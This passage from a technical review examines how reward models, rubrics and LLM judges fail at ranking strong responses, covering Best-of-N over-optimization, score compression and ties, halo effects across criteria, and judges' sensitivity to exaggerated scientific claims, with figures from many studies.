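Yang and colleagues also trained three policies with the refined rubrics. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with and without a correction for response length. The table shows how many percentage points the refined rubrics gained over rubrics written from the prompt alone:

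| Policy | Gain in win rate | Gain after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correction removes most of the benefit for the 7-billion-parameter policy and slightly increases the benefit for the smallest policy. GPT-4.1 was again the judge, so these figures do not measure human preferences.

Yang and colleagues' own method looks for flaws that a comparison of strong responses can miss. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still bad, and another revises the rubric to catch it. This raised average accuracy to 77.1%. The method fits the theorem, since a bad response with a perfect score is the most harmful kind of error.

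### Tests at the top of the scale

Best-of-N sampling can test more directly whether errors at the top of the score range cause over-optimization. If an evaluator picks the highest-scoring of N responses, the winner's percentile u has the density Nu^(N−1), which plays the same role as e^(u/β) in the theorem. With 64 responses, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that picking from more responses can reduce true quality only if quality declines somewhere as the score rises.

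They looked for such declines in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when it chose between two responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three other reward models did worse with every increase in the number of responses.

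Gui and colleagues then tried to predict where limiting the number of responses would help. Their measure of quality at the top of the scale predicted this with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy over all responses, a difference within the margin of error. These results support the idea that failures happen at the top of the scale, but they do not show that developers need a special test to find them. Failures might be more common with more than 32 responses, or when training changes the policy.

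The same paper describes two kinds of noise that can make true quality fall, which bell-curve noise of constant size cannot do. If extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the benefit of selection eventually disappears, and the chosen response is no better than average. If the noise follows a bell curve but is larger for bad responses, selection can end up worse than picking at random.

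Real reward models often show this last pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Suppose correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUC is 0.67, so the reward model is better than guessing. But if both kinds are equally common, incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by 17 to 1 among scores above 4. Here the reward model fails by scoring wrong responses above right ones, rather than by confusing great responses with excellent ones.

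### When a correct ranking is not enough

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is sufficient to guide training. But their theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, and real training may stop or stall well before that. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze the path training takes in a simplified policy with a single prompt.

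In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. These rewards are exactly right, but if the policy initially writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre response and then stalls. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 makes the policy reach the best response sooner. A policy can therefore learn slowly from a correct ranking, and a wide gap between the rewards for great and excellent responses may help more than a narrow one.

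Other errors have little effect in this analysis. A response that scores below the policy's average usually doesn't become more likely, so its exact score hardly matters. The score of a response that the policy almost never writes also matters little, at least for a limited amount of training. At first, such responses may include excellent ones from a much stronger model.

Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust ranking accuracy so that it ignores mistakes in which every worse response scores below the policy's average. In tests with four policies and 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4, and negative in some settings.

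### Distinctions between equally good responses

Refinement assumes that one of the top two responses is better. GPT-4.1's instructions say that the current rubric fails to separate strong responses, and don't let it call the two equally good. For one of their general datasets, Zhang and colleagues chose prompts with an objectively better answer, which avoids much of the problem. For other prompts, a new criterion may reward a difference that doesn't matter.

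*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences can be harmful. The paper measures a reward model's "specificity", the chance that two equally good responses get scores within a small tolerance of each other. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, the reward model Skywork V1 scored the better response clearly higher in 99.2% of pairs of unequal quality, but its specificity was only 42.4%.

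In one experiment, researchers trained reward models to favor correct answers but included some preference pairs that favored hedging words such as "possibly". When these made up 20% of the pairs, the policy learned to hedge excessively, and its answers became less accurate as training went on.

To fix this, they merge scores that are probably equivalent. They run the reward model on each response four times, with a random 2% of its units switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. Responses whose scores are close relative to this uncertainty form a group and receive the same reward. For Skywork V1, grouping raised specificity to 52.5% and lowered discrimination only to 97.4%. For another reward model, GRM, specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, but discrimination fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Policies trained on the grouped rewards did clearly better than those trained on the original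 scores in 10 of 24 comparisons and about as well in the other 14.

Grouping and refinement are compatible, because grouping removes distinctions that do not reflect quality and refinement tries to add ones that do. It is hard to know which kind a new criterion adds. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proposes taking a strong response that violates the criterion, having a model edit it to comply, and comparing the two versions to see whether the edit helped. For a question about which of three numbers is prime, one candidate criterion required checking the options in at least two separate steps. If the edited answer is no better than a correct one-step answer, the criterion is unnecessary.

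A criterion can also be valid but useless for the policy being trained. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a rubric based only on a stronger model's answers may miss the mistakes the weaker model currently makes. If all of the policy's responses pass a criterion, or all fail it, the criterion provides no training signal under GRPO. When every response passes a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) therefore splits it into finer ones, and keeps only those that some of the policy's current responses pass and others fail.

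## LLM judges that give most responses the same high score

Like rubrics, LLM judges can give strong responses the same score. In pointwise scoring, a judge rates one response at a time, and its ratings often fall in a narrow part of the scale. Researchers call this score compression, or a ceiling effect if the ratings cluster at the top. In *You're Hired* (2026), an LLM interviewer gave all ten candidates 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality.

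### Choosing the best of four responses

Bunched scores do the most harm when a developer uses them to choose between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 rated each response on its own, from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given and compared GPT-5's ratings with them.

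GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, it gave both responses the same score. The reference scores tied in only 16% of pairs. Over all responses, GPT-5's ratings still had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept.

To measure what this costs, Landesberg uses "recovery", the share of the possible gain that a judge captures:

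recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Recovery is calculated from the average reference scores of the chosen responses. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking.

Suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If the judge gives all four a 95, the developer has to pick at random and gets 0.74 on average, so recovery on this prompt is zero. Nearly all the loss comes from failing to score the first response above the others, since ties among the last three would make almost no difference.

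### Why the overall correlation is misleading

A judge can do well across a whole dataset by recognizing which prompts tend to get good responses. To measure separately how well a judge ranks responses to the same prompt, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation, which compares GPT-5's deviations with the reference deviations, was only 0.27.

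The overall correlation combines the two parts:

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses. A judge with the same between-prompt agreement that ordered the responses to each prompt at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, but its recovery would be zero.

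Easy comparisons also inflate the results. The dataset includes a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

Five other judges rated the responses to a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
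|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but GPT-5.2 did well on both. Pointwise scoring can therefore work if the judge is good enough. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt one, so the two measures can rank judges differently.

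Recalibrating the scores without changing their order does not improve recovery. When Landesberg did this for the five judges, their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The overall correlation is more misleading on some datasets than on others. On a set of mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness, and the overall and within-prompt correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

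The gap was widest in a pilot in which GPT-4.1-mini chose among four responses from the same model. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot resembles reinforcement learning, which also compares responses from a single model, but its figures are very uncertain because it used only 24 prompts.

### How many scores a judge really uses

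LLM judges use far fewer than the 101 scores available on a scale from 0 to 100. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges rate 15,406 responses from UltraFeedback and changed only the final instruction on verdict format. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used between 33 and 37 different scores, and multiples of five made up 75% to 99.6% of the ratings.

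Counting different scores still overstates the detail, because a judge may use some of them only once or twice. If a judge used k scores equally often, two random responses would tie with a probability of 1/k. Gondara and colleagues therefore divide 1 by the tie rate to get an effective number of scores:

| Scale | Tie rate, random pairs | Effective number of scores | Prompts with a tie for first place |
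|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many scores as the 1–5 scale but is only two to three times as fine in practice. Accept-or-reject verdicts are coarser than either scale and produce a tie for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts.

Gondara and colleagues conclude that the format determines the number of ties almost regardless of the judge. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge with five possible scores must tie at least 20% of random pairs. The responses also matter. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 scored responses on a 0–100 scale and still tied 67% of pairs, probably in part because three of the four responses came from the same model.

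GPT-5's ties come from giving responses to the same prompt the same one or two scores. Having only 20 scores to choose from is a smaller problem. If GPT-5 had spread the responses to each prompt evenly over those scores, only 5% of pairs would have tied. In a simulation, Landesberg rounded a continuous score to 20 levels, and recovery fell only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

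A finer scale can still help, though some of the new distinctions will be wrong. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, moving Llama 3 70B from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale cut its tie rate from 42.5% to 27.1%. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the share it ranked incorrectly rose by 4.3.

The end points of the scale also affect the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same responses on 13 scales and converted the ratings to a 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale and 88.3 with a 0.3–0.7 scale. A high average may therefore be due as much to the scale as to the responses.

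Some statistics obscure the ties in a judge's scores. Suppose response A is better than B, B is better than C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Kendall's τ-a, which counts all three pairs, is 2/3, while τ-b, which adjusts for ties, is 0.82. But a developer who uses this judge to find the best response will pick A only half the time. In Gondara and colleagues' data, the accept-or-reject format had the highest τ-b for two of the three judges, but the lowest τ-a for two of them.

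It is less clear how much these ties matter for training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 copies of a small model, most of them on responses selected with different formats. Several formats did better than random selection, but none clearly beat the others. The experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Whether the judge can detect the difference

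A tie can mean that the judge cannot tell two responses apart, or that it can but gives them the same number. Landesberg investigated this by showing GPT-5 both responses together and asking which was better. GPT-5 could answer A, B or a tie. The test used 7,000 pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
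| Agreement with reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 scored responses separately, it gave both the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores differed. When it compared the responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its choices were right 78.5% of the time. So in most of these pairs, it could tell the responses apart once it saw them together.

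The sample includes 500 easy pairs that set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one. If both methods got all of these right, their agreement on the other 6,500 pairs would be about 57% and 79%, so the easy pairs do not explain the improvement in agreement. They may have a larger effect on recovery, which gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality.

The test also does not prove that GPT-5 had already detected the differences when it scored each response alone. Comparing the responses may have exposed differences it had missed, since a model that sees both can notice, for example, that only one mentions an important exception.

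The advantage is less certain when there are more than two responses. Landesberg ranked four responses to each of 3,741 prompts by combining the available comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, so Landesberg treats this result as exploratory.

When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for each prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Both samples are small, and the GPT-5 result is hard to compare with the main test, where GPT-5's separate scores recovered only 21.0%. Direct comparison used more than twice as many tokens with both judges.

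Direct comparison can fail partly because some judges favor responses in a particular position. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare a response with itself, so the only correct verdict was a tie. Qwen3.5-9B returned a tie 99.6% of the time, but Nemotron 30B did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise tended to pick the first position. In a tournament that showed each pair in only one order, Nemotron picked the first-listed of four responses for 67.5% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from an unbiased judge.

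Weaker judges may be unable to tell two texts apart even when comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. The models could not declare a tie, so the researchers swapped the order of the passages and counted a tie whenever a model changed its choice.

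By this definition, the models tied 24% to 45% of pairs whose passages human assessors had graded differently. They tied almost a third of the pairs that contained one of the best passages and an irrelevant one. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

Qwen3 8B seems to have produced these ties by choosing by position when it was unsure, rather than by guessing afresh each time. On one dataset, it changed its choice in 45% of pairs but chose the worse passage twice in only 4%. If it had been guessing afresh, it would have chosen the worse passage twice about half as often as it changed its choice, or in about 22% of pairs.

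The two studies define ties differently, so their tie rates are not directly comparable. GPT-5's 3.9% includes only the ties it declared, and it might have changed some of its choices if the responses had been in the opposite order. Still, GPT-5 was right on most of the pairs it had previously tied, whereas the small models often had no stable preference. Switching to direct comparison is therefore more promising with a strong judge, and a developer should test both response orders before relying on it.

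An easier option is to show the judge all the responses at once. *You're Hired* did this to deal with its ten nearly identical scores. It gave the interviewer up to ten transcripts side by side and told it to give equal scores only if the answers were "genuinely indistinguishable in quality". An instruction like this will produce more distinctions, but some of them may be arbitrary.

### Compression in mathematics and essay scoring

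A ceiling does not always ruin a judge's ranking. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had LLM judges rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale:

| Judge | Scores | AUC | Top-ranked solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Mostly near 10 | 0.69 | 62.6% |
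| Qwen3-30B | Mostly near 10 | 0.66 | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Spread out | 0.71 | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Spread out | 0.69 | 72.1% |

Qwen3-235B separated correct from incorrect solutions as well as GPT-OSS-20B did, even though its ratings clustered at the top of the scale. It was worse at ranking a correct solution first, which this clustering should affect most. But each judge rated every solution 64 times, and averages of 64 ratings seldom tie. With a single rating per solution, the clustering would probably have hurt the Qwen3 judges more.

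LLM judges can also compress their scores without being generous. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges were harsher than the human graders on average. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth.

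Some of this pattern is a statistical artifact called regression to the mean. Human grades contain errors, so the essays with the lowest grades include some that the grader marked too harshly. A second grader would usually give those essays higher grades, even if they didn't compress the scale.

To avoid this artifact, Sunkavalli used English essays that two people had graded independently, grouped them by the first person's grade, and compared the LLM judges' scores with the second person's grades. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges compressed the scale. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which contains long narrative essays, the judges typically exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. Compression therefore depends on the task and the scoring guide as well as the judge, so developers need to check for it on their own task.

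### Scores from probabilities and activations

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to extract a finer score from this stage:

- **Weighted score:** the probability-weighted average described earlier, here over ratings from 1 to 10.
- **Probability of "yes":** the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good.
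- **Probe:** the output of a probe trained to predict quality from the judge's activations.

All three give real numbers, which rarely tie exactly and do not vary with random sampling. By contrast, when the researchers sampled ten written ratings for each response, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

To test the methods on ranking, the researchers collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini rank them. The table shows the average rank correlation with that ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

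| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

The weighted score improved the ranking for three judges, most of all for Llama. Because the judge produces this score without a second response, the improvement is better evidence than direct comparison that a judge can detect differences that its written score doesn't show.

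With Qwen3 14B, the weighted score was misleading. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a rating of 10 begins with the token for 1. A calculation that uses only the next token would then count a 10 as a 1. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did not follow the prompts for the first two methods at all.

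Probes worked with every judge the researchers tried, but how well they work depends on their training data. The probes in the table were trained on preference pairs from the same dataset as the test prompts. For probes trained to separate strong models' responses from weak models' responses, the correlation was 0.37 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Phi-4, both lower than the correlations for the written scores.

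The probability of "yes" is also compressed, usually falling close to 0 or 1. This lowers its correlation with human ratings on a 1–5 scale, although small differences near 1 can still put responses in the right order. Using only the written verdict would discard most of this ranking information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and uses the result as its baseline for judges that check correctness.

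Averaging over the possible ratings does not always improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifier-like models that output a probability for each level of a rating scale. They compared the most likely level with the average, rounded to the nearest level. With one model, the average was significantly more accurate on four of seven datasets and never significantly worse. With the other, it was better on two and worse on two. The two methods also used slightly different questions, so averaging may not explain all of the differences in accuracy.

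Reasoning before the verdict can remove much of the benefit of averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a judge that first writes out its reasoning often puts most of the probability on a single score. The weighted average is then almost the same as the score the judge writes.

Token probabilities are also poor guides to whether a verdict is right. In Landesberg's test of 490 direct comparisons, when GPT-5's token probabilities gave the first response an average 98% chance of being better, it was better only 61% of the time. Asking GPT-5 to state a probability worked better. Responses it gave an average 88% chance were better 76% of the time. When the small models in Yu and colleagues' study contradicted themselves after the two responses were swapped, their confidence was above 0.95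 in both orders for about three quarters of the pairs.

Developers who cannot see a judge's probabilities can approximate the weighted score by sampling several ratings and averaging them. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five ratings from GPT-5 cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to a better choice. The starting accuracy was well above the 31.6% on the full dataset, so these prompts may not be typical. Resampling only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 ratings per prompt instead of 20.

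## LLM judges that miss what their criteria name

An LLM judge can use its whole scale and still fail to measure the qualities it was told to score. It may base separate scores for correctness and style on the same general impression. If asked whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, it may give an exaggerated version of the claim the same verdict as the original.

### Five criteria that behave like one

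In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers to 500 difficult prompts. A judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The researchers told four judges to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style without mixing these criteria, to consider how much each should count for that prompt, and then to give an overall verdict. Each comparison had five possible outcomes, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

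The judges' scores on the five criteria were almost interchangeable. In one setting, the rank correlation, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because the five scores then hold little more information than one.

They also measured "schematic adherence", which is how well the criterion scores predict the overall verdict. They fitted the equation

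verdict = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + … + β₅ · style + error

and a more flexible version that adds squares and products of the scores. The measure is the R² of whichever version fits better. For most judges, the criteria left much of the variance in verdicts unexplained:

| Judge | Variance in verdicts not explained by the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
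| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats this unexplained variance as influence from outside the rubric. But a judge can follow its rubric and still have a low R². Under the instruction to weigh the criteria for each prompt, a judge could use only correctness on half of the prompts and only style on the other half. If the correctness and style scores are unrelated, an equation with fixed weights explains only half of the variance in that judge's verdicts. Random variation in the verdicts also lowers R².

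Unreadable output may also have distorted the figures. When the researchers could not extract a score, they recorded "no preference". For DeepSeek-R1 this happened with 8% to 40% of criterion scores, depending on the setting, and at almost the same rate for all five criteria. If the five scores usually went missing together, the substitution made them look more alike. If the verdict was still readable, the substitution also made it harder to predict from the scores. Unreadable output can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, because only 0.06% of its scores were unreadable.

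### How merged criteria can leave verdicts unexplained

The two findings seem to conflict. If one general impression determined all five criterion scores, it should also determine the verdict, so any single criterion would predict the verdict well. Five nearly identical scores could still predict the verdict badly, but only if the judge often chose answer B after scoring answer A higher on every criterion.

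More likely, the two measures use different levels of aggregation. The R² figures describe individual judgments, while the correlations may compare the average scores of whole models, though Feuer and colleagues do not say so explicitly. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would hide most of the disagreement between criteria.

Suppose real differences between models account for 10% of the variance in every score, and the other 90% is independent noise. Across individual judgments, any two criteria correlate at 0.1, and all five together explain about 4% of the variance in verdicts. Averaging each model's scores over 500 prompts divides the noise variance by 500. The correlation between criteria then rises to 0.98, and the criteria explain about 98% of the variance in average verdicts.

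The benchmark's final rankings fit this account. Feuer and colleagues found that the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the rankings with the simple equation and 100% with the flexible one. They conclude that the ranking method hides uncertainty in the judgments. However, any ranking based on hundreds of judgments averages out noise, which is a reason to use many prompts. The perfect fit may also have been guaranteed, because the flexible equation has 21 coefficients and no set in the study has more than 12 models, so the equation would fit any single set exactly.

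If the correlations come from model averages, they show only that models that scored better on one criterion also scored better on the others. The judges could still have told the criteria apart within a single comparison.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the "halo effect" when a rater's general impression of a person or a piece of work influences the scores for specific qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on human raters from as early as 1920, and they had their LLM judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid the effect.

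High correlations between scores on different criteria are only weak evidence of a halo effect, because good answers may be good in every respect. The models that Feuer and colleagues compared ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably does worse on every criterion. Even a perfect judge's scores for these models would be correlated across criteria. The instructions also linked two criteria by telling the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

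Sunkavalli tried to separate halo from real quality in his study of essay grading. On the Brazilian practice essays, the average correlation between a judge's scores on the five official criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the LLM judges, compared with 0.64 for the human grades. He then fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and measured how the prediction errors correlated between criteria. If a judge marks an essay higher than predicted for grammar, a halo would tend to raise the essay's mark for argument above the prediction too.

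By this measure, the LLM judges had an average halo of 0.26 on the Brazilian essays. Trained human raters had values near zero on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. The comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people, but the essays and criteria were different. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, the result reversed:

| English essays | LLM judges, median | LLM judges, range | Two human raters |
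|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human values rose because Sunkavalli fitted people and judges together this time, although the human ratings were the same. The measure changes too much with the fitting method to show which group has more halo, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

Asking for each criterion in a separate request reduced the halo in five of six cheap judges and lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of the reduction may come from the random variation that each request adds, which lowers correlations even if the general impression still influences each score. When Feuer and colleagues also tried separate requests, the scores changed a great deal, but the rankings of the models stayed largely the same.

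### Damaging one quality at a time

Comparing LLM judges with people on the same texts helps show whether a judge's scores for different criteria are correlated only because good texts tend to be good in every respect. Hu, Gao and colleagues (*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries on fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. For most pairs of criteria, its scores were more strongly correlated than human experts' scores for the same summaries. Some of this difference may be due to random errors in the human ratings, which lower correlations. The researchers sampled several ratings from GPT-3.5 for each summary, which averages out some of its errors.

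Editing the texts gives a clearer answer, because the researcher controls which quality changes. Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit that each damage one quality. In one example, a summary says that Josh wants to buy a tablet and plans to call Brian after work. Misspelling some of the words should lower the scores for grammar and fluency, because the definition of fluency includes grammar. Replacing "tablet" with "smartphone" should lower the score for agreement with the source but not for grammar.

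For each edit and each criterion, the test calculates

average drop = mean of (score of the original text − score of the edited text)

Damaging one quality of a text should clearly lower the judge's scores for that quality and for any broader criterion that includes it, and leave its other scores unchanged. If misspellings also lower the score for factual agreement, the judge is mixing its criteria. If only the expected scores fall, high correlations between the judge's scores on ordinary texts come from qualities that vary together in those texts.

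Hu and colleagues applied the edits to 1,000 texts and report that the judges, including GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, confused criteria. Those judges are now old. Feuer and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so it is uncertain how far their judges merged the five criteria. A developer could test for this by changing one number in a correct answer and checking whether the style score falls with the correctness score.

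### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues use edits to measure two properties of a judge. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that changes only the wording. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct answer:

S = P(verdict stays the same | only the wording changed)

R = P(verdict changes | the correct verdict changed)

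Most earlier tests of bias in judges measure only S. They reorder or reformat an answer and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every text the same verdict passes all such tests. Its verdict never changes after a harmless edit or a meaningful one, so its S is 1 and its R is 0. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

Averaging S and R gives both of these useless judges 0.5. With more weight on S, the constant judge scores higher. If S counts for 90% of the total, the constant judge scores 0.9, while a judge with 0.85 on both S and R scores 0.85.

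Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single number can separate valid judges from broken ones. The sum S + R − 1 is zero for any judge that changes its verdict equally often after meaningful and harmless edits, including both useless judges, and it is positive only if meaningful edits change the verdict more often. But it doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A judge with an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.35 gets 0.3, and so does one with those values swapped.

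Another gap in R's definition is that it counts a change of verdict in either direction, so a judge that prefers the exaggerated version of a claim would count as sensitive.

### Testing judges on exaggerated claims

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Take the claim "The drug may reduce pain in older women". Their edits fall into three groups:

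| Type of edit | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | The drug may reduce pain in adults. | Yes |
| Stronger commitment | The drug reduces pain in older women. | Yes |
| Wording only | In older women, the drug may reduce pain. | No |

A language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then decided which sentence in each pair, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. They did not know which sentence was the original. The LLM judges came from other model families.

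This step turned out to require people. In an earlier version, an edit passed only if the checking model judged that it widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 verified commitment edits it checked, each time detecting that the sentence had changed but judging the change unimportant. If Chen and colleagues had kept that rule, they would have tested the judges only on exaggerations a language model could already detect.

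The annotators labelled 478 pairs and agreed 85% of the time. The final test used 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. The remaining harmless edits changed formatting, tone or word order. Length is one of the best-known influences on LLM judges, so S would probably be lower if the test included those longer edits.

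Each judge graded every sentence, and the researchers cut the grading scale at one point to turn grades into verdicts. They chose a cut for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. The last column of the table applies the formula from above:

| Judge | S | R | R, wider scope | R, stronger commitment | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
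| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.264 |

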